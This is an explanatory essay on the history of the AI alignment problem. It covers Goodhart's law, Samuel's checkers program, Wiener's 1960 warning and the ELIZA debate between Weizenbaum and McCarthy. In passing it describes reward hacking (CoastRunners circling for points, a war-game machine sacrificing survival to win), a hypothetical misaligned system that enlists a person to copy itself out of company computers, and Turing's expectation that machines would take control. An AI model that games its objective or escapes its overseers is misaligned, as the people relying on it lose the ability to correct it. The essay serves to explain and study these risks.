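# The history of the alignment problem, from early artificial intelligence to courts, medicine, education and research

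## What the alignment problem is and how to recognise it

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making a machine do what people intend when they can give it only an incomplete statement or measure of that intention. The term comes from research on artificial intelligence (AI), but the worry is older. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The problem can arise wherever people give a machine a job that used to take human judgment. As of 2026, those jobs include scoring defendants, ranking patients, grading pupils and answering legal questions.

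Suppose an office manager leaves a note telling a new cleaner to take everything off the desks and wipe them down. The next morning the desks are clean, but a signed contract, a pair of glasses and somebody's half-finished drawings are in the bin. The cleaner did what the note said, but the manager also wanted people to be able to go on with their work, and left that out because nobody thinks to write such things down. Most cleaners would have guessed it, or asked. A machine takes unwritten wishes like this into account only as far as its makers managed to build them in.

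In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Gabriel (2020) makes the same point with two examples. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got exactly that. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers trained a program to raise its score, and it ran up a high score by steering the boat in circles without ever finishing the race. The program had no bug in the ordinary sense, and it was good at what the researchers had trained it to do.

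### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

An objective is what people build or train a system to achieve, such as a score to raise or an error to lower. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, as the score in CoastRunners stood in for racing well. Designers use proxies because what they care about is usually hard to measure. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, finds proxies at every stage of building a system: the task stands in for a real-world problem, the formula the system optimises stands in for the true goal, and the test data stand in for the world in which people will use the system.

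A proxy can work well for years and then fail when somebody starts to optimise for it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalised this into what is now called Goodhart's law. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) puts it, a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

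An invented helpline shows the mechanism. The manager wants callers' problems solved, but can easily count only closed calls. A clerk can work in four ways:

| How the clerk works | Calls closed per hour (proxy) | Problems solved per hour (goal) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Brisk | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Skips the follow-up questions | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Cuts off every hard call | 15 | 3 | 12 |

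At first all the clerks are either unhurried or brisk, and the number of closed calls is an excellent guide to the number of solved problems, because two more closed calls mean two more solved problems. Then the manager starts paying a bonus for each closed call. A clerk who wants the largest bonus cuts off every hard call. The number of closed calls nearly doubles, from 8 to 15, but the number of solved problems drops from 7 to 3.

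The manager mistakenly trusted a correlation that held only among the ways of working already in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between proxy and goal in one setting does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy value also has the highest expected goal value. Optimisation selects from everything that is possible, including conduct that nobody had a reason to try before and that the observed correlation therefore does not cover.

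The harm done by optimising a proxy varies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimisation by keeping only the cases in which the proxy M exceeds some threshold m, and then raising m. The harm depends on how this changes E[G | M > m], the average value of the goal G among the remaining cases. If this average rises to its maximum, the proxy does no harm. In the "weak" form of Goodhart's law it stays below the maximum, and in the "strong" form it falls to its minimum. If the four ways of working at the helpline are equally common, and the manager keeps only clerks who close at least 6, then 8, then 10, then 15 calls, the average number of solved problems rises slightly from 5.25 to 5.33, then falls to 4.5 and finally to 3, the lowest number for any of the four ways of working.

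Which form appears depends heavily on how often extreme discrepancies occur compared with extreme values of the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that as very large discrepancies become relatively more common, optimising the proxy goes from useless to harmful. A very high value of M can come from a large success or a large discrepancy, so if large discrepancies are more common, selecting the highest M mostly selects discrepancy. For example, 12 of the 15 calls that the worst clerk closes each hour are discrepancy.

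*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that stronger optimisation of a proxy does not always reduce performance on the target. LaCroix cites AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a case where alignment was comparatively easy because the target was narrow and easy to define formally. Where stronger optimisation does cause harm, Gabriel mentions "satisficing", which means aiming for enough of something instead of the most, as a possible partial remedy. The helpline manager could pay the bonus only up to eight calls an hour, but would need to know that problems start at that point.

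Goodhart's law also affects AI developers' own measurements. A benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, is informative only while its scores track the underlying ability. *Why machines will still not rule the world* lists ways that link weakens: developers train on public data that contain the test questions, report results selectively, or tune a system to the tastes of the people who rate it.

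### Where a machine's behaviour comes from

Machines get their behaviour in three main ways, and the gap between wish and objective opens in a different place in each.

Expert systems are programs that reason from rules written by hand with the help of human specialists. The people who write these rules know what they are for, but do not write that into the program. *What is AI?*, an explainer from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of a driving system with a rule to stop at a red light. The rule is meant to prevent accidents, but that purpose appears nowhere in the system, so the machine has only the rule to follow in a situation its designers did not foresee.

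A machine can also learn from records. Developers supply many past cases, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs fit them. This is the most common form of machine learning, the practice of setting a program's behaviour by adjusting it to data or feedback instead of writing every rule. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to continue or answer text, begin this way. The records reflect the habits and omissions that went into them, and the OECD notes that the engineers may not know what objectives are implicit in the data.

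Finally, developers can have people rate a machine's outputs and train it to produce more of what the raters like. This is the idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which chatbot developers use. It helps when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can recognise a good answer. The proxy here is the raters' approval, and raters can like an answer that is wrong.

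### Telling a wrong objective from other failures

Plenty of harm from machines has causes other than misalignment, and the most common is error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out. The operators' request was fine, but the agent carried it out badly.

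One way to tell an error from a wrong objective is to imagine the same system doing its assigned job better. A better-informed grid agent would have spared the line, so its fault was an error. A more skilful player of CoastRunners, trained on the same score, would go round in circles more efficiently, so the fault lay in the objective. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) calls the first kind of harm incompetence and the second misdirected competence. The difference matters in practice because making a system more capable, the usual remedy for error, can increase the harm from a wrong objective.

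In misuse, the machine does what its user wants, but the user wants something harmful, as when a hacker gets help attacking infrastructure. Aligning the machine better with its user does not prevent this and may increase the danger. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle some approaches need not. The paper is about future systems with general intelligence, but the basic tension already exists in any tool that follows instructions faithfully.

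Other disputes are about whose values count. A recommender system on a social media site picks the posts that people are most likely to click. Jha and colleagues observe that such a system can work as its designers intend and still be blamed for addiction and political polarisation. Stating the designers' goal more carefully would not settle this dispute, because the critics object to the goal itself. A company and its customers can have the same kind of dispute. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) examines AI assistants that advance the developer's interests at the user's expense, and stresses that the developer chose, maintains and can revise every feature the user encounters.

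Real cases often mix these. Shah and colleagues say their list of risks is incomplete and its entries overlap, and they imagine a misaligned system that enlists a malicious person to help copy it out of the company's computers. The recommender is a more ordinary mixture. If its designers believe that clicks show enjoyment, they have a bad proxy, because, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out, a person may click on a link without benefiting from it. If they know this but keep the objective because clicks bring in money, they have a conflict of interest. The software could be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires finding out what the designers wanted and knew, which outsiders often can't do.

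### The narrow and the broad sense of alignment

Whether that recommender is "misaligned" depends on how broadly the word is defined. In the narrow sense, a system is aligned if it does what its operator intends. Some researchers narrow this further to what the system is trying to do, so an assistant that tries to help but misunderstands the request counts as aligned but mistaken. Shah and colleagues also define misalignment in terms of the developer's intent, as an AI system knowingly causing harm against that intent. They read "knowingly" very loosely, to include biases picked up in training, but their definition excludes harm that the developer intended.

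In the broad sense, a system is aligned if its effects on people are good. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* cites a 2025 account by Gabriel and Keeling that involves four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. Each pair can be aligned or misaligned. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) also use the broad sense in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, where "social value misalignment" refers to tools in criminal justice and health care that conflict with requirements such as fairness.

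The narrow sense is easier to check. It also seems to let engineers work on making a system follow a given aim while others argue about which aim is right. Gabriel doubts that the two tasks can be separated so cleanly. Much of machine learning works by maximising a number, which suits moral theories that tell people to produce as much good as possible. It suits theories built on individual rights much less well, because a right is supposed to hold even when breaking it would raise the total. If so, engineers have already settled part of the moral question when they choose the method.

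In a third use, alignment means that very capable future systems do not pursue goals of their own against human interests. Jha and colleagues argue that the three meanings can conflict in practice. Making chatbots invent fewer facts helps the people whom false answers would mislead, but a researcher who mainly fears an AI takeover may object because it also makes the systems more competent. They conclude that no single ideal of alignment could cover all three meanings. That seems right, at least as a reason to specify which one is meant. Someone who calls a hospital's program "aligned" may mean only that it does exactly what the hospital intends, even if it fails the patients.

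### Four questions

Four questions, put to each case alike, make it possible to compare a program from the 1950s with one from 2026:

1. What did people want?
2. What did they give the machine, or train it to do?
3. Who could notice an error and stop it?
4. Who bore the cost?

Comparing the answers to questions 1 and 2 exposes a bad proxy. Question 3 is needed because even a perfectly specified objective can end in failure if nobody can check the results. LaCroix borrows from economics the principal-agent problem, which arises when one person delegates work to another and cannot fully observe it, as an employer does with an employee. The OECD warns that when a system keeps adapting after release, later changes can invalidate assurances about its safety, so checking once may not be enough. Question 4 concerns the people who had no say in the objective. LaCroix thinks we should ask whether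 a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it.

Predictive policing, LaCroix's own main example, illustrates these questions. On a charitable reading, police departments hoped to reduce crime by sending officers where they would do most good. Nobody can observe crimes that have not happened yet, so developers trained the programs on records of past arrests. Arrests measure police activity better than they measure crime. Heavily patrolled neighbourhoods had many recorded arrests, so the program sent more officers there, and their arrests went into the data for the next round. To the department, this could easily look like a run of correct predictions. The residents, who were harmed by it, were best placed to see what was going wrong but had the least power to correct it.

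## Wiener, Samuel and the learning checkers program

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent his spare time getting a computer to learn checkers. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that improved by playing against people and versions of itself. It lost to Samuel at first but eventually beat him. Norbert Wiener thought this result mattered well beyond checkers, and in 1960 he and Samuel argued about it in the journal *Science*.

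### How the program played and learned

Checkers has simple rules, but no computer of the time could explore every path through a game. Samuel estimated that doing so would involve about 10^40 choices of move and take 10^21 centuries, even at three choices every billionth of a second. His program therefore looked a few moves ahead and estimated how good the resulting positions were.

The estimate was a weighted sum. The program measured features of the board, such as its lead in pieces or the number of squares it could move to, multiplied each measurement f by a weight w, and added up the results:

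score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

A player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent unable to move, but the end of the game was usually too many moves ahead for the program to calculate. Samuel used the lead in pieces as the main proxy for winning, and counted a king as one and a half ordinary men. It was a good proxy because the player with more pieces usually wins.

The program also had to allow for an opponent who wants the opposite result. Suppose it can make two moves, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. After the first move, the replies lead to positions that score 8 and −3. After the second, they lead to positions that score 2 and 1. A sensible opponent would choose the reply with the lower score, so the first move is worth −3 and the second is worth 1, and the program plays the second. Programmers call this procedure minimax. Samuel's program normally looked at least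 three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and went further when a capture was pending. On an IBM 704 it usually took about 30 seconds to choose a move.

Samuel drew up the list of features, but the program set most of the weights itself. Two versions of it played each other. Version A changed its weights after each move, while version B kept the same weights for a whole game. If A won, B took over A's weights. The program worked out which way to change a weight by comparing two scores for the same position, one calculated from the position alone and one calculated by looking ahead. If the two differed, the look-ahead score was probably more accurate.

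Here is a simplified version of one such adjustment, with invented numbers. The program is level on pieces, has three more squares to move to than its opponent, and is slightly behind in the centre of the board. At a glance it scores the position at 4. Looking ahead, it finds that it can win a piece and reach a position worth 10, so the first score was 6 too low. It now adds to each adjustable weight 0.05 × 6 × the measurement of that feature:

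| Feature | Measurement | Old weight | Old contribution | New weight | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in pieces | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 (fixed) | 0 |
| Lead in mobility | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| Lead in the centre | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1.7 | −1.7 |
| Score | | | 4 | | 7 |

The program gives more weight to mobility, which pointed the right way, and less to the centre, which pointed the wrong way. The new score of 7 is closer to 10, and after many such corrections the program can recognise a promising position without searching as far.

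Samuel did not let the program choose the sign of the piece term. He explained that if he had reversed it, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them. He called the sign "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task".

A second kind of learning caused a smaller problem of the same type. The program stored positions it had met, with their scores, for later use. With two kings against one, a player can win from almost any arrangement of the board. Once the program had stored all these arrangements as wins, every move scored equally well, and nothing directed it to finish the game. Samuel had wanted it to win reasonably soon, but the scores didn't reflect that. He fixed this by shrinking a score slightly for each extra move, so that the program preferred quick wins and slow defeats. He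 noted that several early attempts at machine learning had failed because they lacked such a sense of direction.

The program needed only eight or ten hours of play to become better than Samuel, who by his own account was not a very good player. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported that weight adjustment worked quickly at first but soon reached a plateau, because the program could only reweigh features that people had listed for it. The experts who helped with the list were among the best players in the world, but they could not put most of their knowledge into words. In a 1965 match, the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games played by mail and drew one hurried game in person. Even so, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the work gave people the false impression that checkers was solved, and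 researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years.

### Wiener's warning

In May 1960 Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that learning machines made it unsafe to conclude that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing. People drew that conclusion from the popular belief, which Wiener disputed, that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it.

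Wiener began with the checkers programs. If a program's weights are fixed, an opponent who finds a weakness can keep exploiting it. A program that revises its weights can correct the weakness. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours such programs could beat the people who wrote them, using tactics those people had not foreseen. He inferred that the designer loses an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. Anyone could have read the weights in Samuel's program, but a person could not predict its play twelve moves into a game just from knowing that the weight for mobility had risen from 2 to 2.9.

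Speed makes this loss of understanding dangerous. Wiener accepted that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might do so only after the machine had finished. A driver who senses a wall too late hits it even if his brakes are perfect. Wiener also compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work normally but who cannot stand because he does not feel what position his body is in. An off switch has the same limitation, because somebody has to know in time that it is needed.

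Wiener thought trouble was likely whenever two controllers working at very different speeds had to act together, whichever was faster. He applied this to scientists, who work quickly as individuals, while science as a whole moves so slowly that none of them lives to see much of where it leads. He therefore rejected the assumption that the faster people put each new power to use, the better.

The last part of Wiener's argument is about purposes. He thought it quite likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to fire missiles. Programmers could not train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to use a war game with rules for victory. If those rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points. Researchers now call this general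 pattern, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what people wanted the measure to capture, reward hacking.

Wiener's civilian example needs no advanced technology. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy may have bankrupted him, and a more efficient factory would only have done so sooner.

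Wiener found the same literalness in old stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards, a representative of the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 as consolation.

Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", rather than a "colorful imitation" of it. People who quote this sentence often leave out the condition about interruption, but the argument depends on it. An incomplete purpose produces an unsatisfactory result, which becomes disastrous if people cannot notice and correct the mistake.

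Wiener also compared machines to slaves. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and completely obedient, which he thought was impossible. A clever Greek slave must often have run the affairs of his duller Roman master. As machines became more capable, he wrote, they would come closer to dominating people, as the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted in the nineteenth century.

### Samuel's refutation

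Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passages reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie, has no will and, malfunctions aside, produces only what people have put into it. Its apparent intentions, he argued, are those its programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. He wrote that anyone who denies this must believe either that magic is real or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

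The checkers program strongly supports this reply. Its weights changed, but Samuel had written the rule for changing them. It gave weight to mobility only because mobility helped to predict positions that scored well by a standard he had set. However long it played, its goal would never have changed from winning at checkers to losing or to something unrelated. Its unexpected tactics did not show a will of its own, just as a pocket calculator does not show one by giving answers that its designer never worked out. Samuel's position also rightly leaves the blame for a program's behavior with the programmer, whose intentions it carries out.

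Samuel still held this view two decades later. In March 1981 he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on an early paper by Wiener about automatic machinery. Samuel (1981) called that paper level-headed but wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good.

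### Does Samuel's premise answer Wiener?

Wiener could accept that machines have no will and keep most of his argument. The bottle factory in his example has no will, but it still ruins its owner because he specified production but not sales.

Samuel's reply conflates two meanings of "intention", what a programmer wants and what a programmer specifies. His own example of the reversed sign shows the difference. If he had entered a minus sign by mistake, the program's aim would still have come entirely from him, but the program would have worked against what he wanted and become steadily better at it.

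Samuel would have spotted that mistake within a game or two, which explains much of his confidence. He wanted good play and had a reliable proxy for it. He could watch every move, at two a minute, and change many of the program's settings by hand whenever he liked. If something went wrong, he lost some computer time. With the war machine, the country's aim is survival but the machine pursues a definition of victory, there may be no time to stop it, and the harm falls on people who never saw the rules of the game. Samuel's experience was good evidence about his own program, but weak evidence about a machine with a poorly chosen objective that nobody could check in time.

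Wiener had conceded the point about will years before, in the 1952 paper that Samuel was reviewing in 1981. Samuel quoted its statement that the dangers of the machine are not those of an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and added that this conclusion was still valid. Both men traced the danger to human error, but they disagreed about how reassuring this was. Knowing whose mistake it was does not help much if a machine can carry it out faster than anyone can notice it.

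Samuel's objection is stronger against the comparison with slaves. A Greek philosopher enslaved in a Roman household might have steered his master largely because he had wishes of his own, and the checkers program has nothing like them. Wiener could have argued, without assuming that machines have a will, that an intelligent assistant makes decisions its master can't check. But his talk of machines dominating people invites the reading that Samuel attacked.

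The 1981 verdict is harder to assess. Samuel was right that twenty years had passed without the disasters Wiener described, and this counts against any suggestion that they were close. But Wiener's warning was conditional, and most computers of those years did not meet the condition. Samuel himself observed that they had been used mainly to store and process information, work that usually leaves people time to check the results and seldom involves a machine that learns. In what looks like a draft of the same comments, he guessed that recent advances in computer chips would have made Wiener much more worried.

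### Turing and Good

The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted before Wiener that machines might escape human control. In his 1951 lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip people, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Like Wiener, he referred to Samuel Butler. Turing expected this to happen because the machines would be more capable than people, and he did not say that anybody would have given them the wrong purpose. Wiener's bottle factory, by contrast, can ruin its owner while being far less intelligent than he is.

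In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

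That proviso and the speed of the process both overlap with Wiener's concern. But Good's argument depends on a machine that can improve its own design, which neither Samuel's program nor a bottle factory could do. Wiener's prediction is less dramatic, but because it requires only an incomplete instruction and a late correction, it applies to far more machines, including every machine of his day that people could not check in time.

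### What Wiener added in 1964

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener returned to the claim that the designer builds in all of a learning machine's intelligence. He did not mention Samuel's refutation, but his answer bears on it. He wrote that the claim is true in one sense, but that the designer has not foreseen all the machine's new habits, because a designer who had would easily beat it. Wiener also made the evidence sound less impressive than he had in 1960, saying that Samuel had been no expert at checkers and could win again after some further instruction and practice.

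In the book, Wiener describes more sharply how literally machines follow instructions. He expected automatic machines that learn to behave like magic, which, if it grants anything, grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". A machine programmed to win a war game will pursue victory even if its own side is exterminated, unless the programmers include survival in the definition of victory.

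He then explained why people cannot always solve this by wording the wish more carefully. A learning machine needs a clear test of success. Checkers has one, since nobody can doubt who has won. The croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland* has none, because the Queen keeps changing the rules and winning means nothing. Translation falls in between. A good translation gives its readers the same impression that the original gave its own readers, but Wiener did not believe that linguists could turn this into formal rules. He suggested having one machine translate an English text into Danish and a second translate it back, then comparing the result with the original. He called this test necessary but not sufficient. A bad Danish translation could still pass if the second machine happened to undo the first machine's errors.

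Wiener's preferred solution was to add a human critic. An expert translator would teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher does, and choose among the translations it produced. This closely resembles training on human feedback, although he wanted a qualified expert to have the final say, at least at first.

The critic also helps with the problem of time. People usually pursue a goal in stages, compare each stage with what they expected, and turn back if something looks wrong. Wiener described this as feedback that passes through us. If designers build the whole loop into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, they must foresee every difficulty. He said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He was also sceptical of "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, for example by making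 a pump empty itself instead of exploding. They protect against dangers that engineers already understand, but very little against one that nobody has recognised.

Wiener thought that incomplete purposes had done little harm in the past largely because people lacked the power to carry them out thoroughly. This may be the book's most useful idea for comparing old cases with new ones, in which the objective may be the same but the machine is far more powerful.

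He also described a human motive that his 1960 paper had left out. Some of the people he called "gadget worshipers" admire machines for their speed and accuracy, but he suspected that they also want to escape responsibility. They can leave a dangerous decision to a device that seems objective and that they do not fully understand. Wiener admitted that this motive is hard to establish in any particular case. It still complicates Samuel's argument, because although Samuel was right that the intentions come from people, a machine can make it easier for those people to deny that the intentions are theirs.

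Wiener applied his advice to medical diagnosis machines, which were already fashionable in plans for the future. He wrote that they might pick out facts for the doctor but had no need to complete the diagnosis alone, and that a machine that did so by a fixed policy would sooner or later cause much illness and many deaths. Even a good division of labour would need regular revision as knowledge changed. It would also need a competent critic, and he pointed out that there are no experts in atomic war. Wiener objected to leaving the machine without a competent judge, whereas the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum later argued that people should keep some jobs from computers however well computers could do them.

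## ELIZA and the argument over judges and psychiatrists

Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). ELIZA was a chatbot that held typed conversations in English and, in its best-known version, answered roughly as a psychotherapist might. Some users thought that it understood them. Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that computers should not decide court cases or treat psychiatric patients, even if they could. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought the book muddled and hostile to science, and the two men argued about it over the computer network that linked their universities.

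### How ELIZA produced its replies

ELIZA looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it and fitted some of the pieces into a stock phrase. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) called the list of keywords and rules a script. The program could run any script, and versions existed in Welsh and German.

Weizenbaum printed the whole psychotherapist script, so a reader can work out the program's replies by hand. In the sample conversation, the user types "My mother takes care of me." The program reads the sentence from left to right and swaps the first and second person, giving "your mother takes care of you". It also looks up each word in its list of keywords. "My" is the only keyword here with its own rules for breaking up a sentence. It has a rank of 2, so a keyword with a higher rank would have displaced it. The word "computer" has a rank of 50, because a patient who mentions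 computers to a computer may be worried about them.

The program then tries the first pattern listed under "my", which has five parts:

| Part | What the pattern allows | What it matches here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any words, or none | (nothing) |
| 2 | The word "your" | your |
| 3 | Any words, or none | (nothing) |
| 4 | A member of the family | mother |
| 5 | Any words, or none | takes care of you |

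The pattern fits because the script labels "mother" as a family word. The pattern has four replies, which the program uses in turn. It had used the first, "Tell me more about your family", one sentence earlier. The second is "Who else in your family" followed by part 5, so the program prints "Who else in your family takes care of you".

If the user had typed "My father died on Tuesday" instead, the same steps would have produced "Who else in your family died on Tuesday", because no rule depends on what the words in part 5 mean.

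If a sentence contained no keyword, the program usually printed something noncommittal, such as "Please go on". It could also return to an earlier remark, because it stored a reworded copy of any sentence in which "my" was the highest-ranking keyword. When the user types the single word "Bullies" at the end of the sample conversation, the program asks whether that has "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here", which she had mentioned early on. The program printed this question because her last message contained no keyword, though it looks like a therapist's insight.

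Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. The patient supplies the knowledge and insight that the program lacks.

Weizenbaum did not think ELIZA understood its users. He wrote that the test of understanding is whether somebody can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, and ELIZA discarded almost everything it received. He admitted that one of the program's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. A useful successor would have to reveal its misunderstandings so that people could correct them. Users wanted a listener who understood them, but the script only appeared to understand, and it hid its mistakes from the only people who could have noticed them.

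### The ELIZA effect and Colby's proposal

Weizenbaum hoped that once he explained how ELIZA worked, readers would say "I could have written that" and stop being impressed. But he also reported that some people had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Users wanted to talk to it in private (IEEE Spectrum, *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*). In one version of a much-repeated story, Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read logs of people's conversations.

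*Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) notes that people later named this reaction the ELIZA effect. It is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its words resemble those of a person who understands. Technical knowledge may not offer much protection. *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*, in The New Republic, reports that OpenAI's head of safety described having a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with ChatGPT within days of the release of its voice mode. This is a single anecdote, and ChatGPT handles language far better than ELIZA did, but she presumably understood the program better than most users do.

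Weizenbaum's 1966 paper already connected the effect with serious decisions. He wrote that people increasingly acted on computer output, and that whoever was responsible for interpreting it had to decide how far to believe it. ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of judgment that deserved belief, and he saw a danger in that.

Nobody tested ELIZA on patients, and Weizenbaum did not think anyone should. But a month after his paper appeared, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues published a proposal for treating patients by computer, *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966), which they called a preliminary communication. Like ELIZA, their programs let people type whatever they wished, but the aim was to help them as a psychotherapist would. In 1967 Colby answered anyone who found this inhuman by writing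 that herding thousands of patients into mental hospitals was already dehumanising, and that computers might give those patients a chance of being treated as individuals again.

### What a judge knows

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that he had written in his book that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. Critics often took him to be saying the opposite, that computers could never be very intelligent. He argued that people acquire much of what they know by growing up among other people, with human needs. A computer would have to learn from different experience, so its intelligence, however great, would remain alien to some human affairs.

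A custody case illustrates Weizenbaum's point. A judge deciding which parent a child should live with was once a child who depended on adults who might leave. A programmer can give a computer thousands of custody rulings and psychological findings, but in Weizenbaum's view it would still not have the knowledge the judge gained from that experience.

In the book, Weizenbaum frames the issue as a question: what does a judge, or a psychiatrist, know that we cannot tell a computer? He says McCarthy asked this about judges and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought it obscene even to ask. Their letters of 1976 do not record when or where McCarthy asked the question, so the attribution rests on Weizenbaum's account.

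Several scientists who disliked Weizenbaum's book thought he had a point here. The geneticist Lederberg (1976) dismissed many of his other arguments as statements of personal faith, but was persuaded that compassion and judgment need the lifelong experience of having been human. He added that we should demand the same qualification of the people we trust for moral leadership.

Kuipers (1976), writing from MIT's AI laboratory in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, also accepted that a vast cultural gulf would separate an intelligent computer from people. He reasoned that a computer would be unsuitable as a psychiatrist or judge because both need to share much of the culture of the people they deal with. But he called this a technical judgment, not a moral one. The difference matters because a technical obstacle can shrink. A language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing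 has absorbed far more of that shared culture than any program of 1976.

In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) objected that people who are both deaf and blind have very different experiences from everyone else, yet develop surprisingly similar views of the world. This is a good argument against the idea that understanding requires the same experience. It is weaker against Weizenbaum's full claim, because a deaf and blind person still has a human body and grows up in the care of other people.

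Weizenbaum's earlier work also complicates his argument. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) had argued that no human or machine ever understands anyone absolutely, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. On that view, he had to show that judging requires a kind of understanding only people can have, since human judges, like computers, would understand a defendant imperfectly.

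### "Ought not"

Weizenbaum drew a moral conclusion from the claim about alien intelligence. In the passage Berry quotes from the book, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may even be correct, but he still thinks computers ought not to be given such tasks.

In a draft review, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum was hard to pin down because his book makes extreme statements and later contradicts them. Sarasin (2022), rereading it more than forty years later, also found it sweeping and contradictory. The passage about judges, for example, makes two different arguments. The first is that since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". Weizenbaum could drop this objection if somebody found out how. The second is that even when a computer decides correctly,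 it does so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". McCarthy attacked this second argument, which no improvement in the machine could answer.

Weizenbaum also thought that scientists should give up some kinds of research, including projects that put a computer in the place of "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love" and projects whose side effects would be irreversible and not entirely foreseeable.

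### If the machine cures people

McCarthy's reply started from a premise both men accepted, that psychotherapy is sometimes worth doing. He agreed that nobody should give a computer a task that no one should do. But patients go to therapists to get better, so he asked what would be wrong with a machine that cured them.

He wanted the program to go through the precautions customary in medicine, with tests of whether it worked and of its side effects. If it passed, a critic would have to explain to sick people why they should stay sick. That is harder to do in the crowded hospitals Colby described, where many patients would otherwise get very little attention from anyone.

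McCarthy also worried about who would enforce Weizenbaum's prohibitions. He asked how "obscenity" in research was defined and how a graduate student could be sure of avoiding it. He thought vague moral standards attract people who want power over others, and he had seen activists propose ways to stop work like Colby's.

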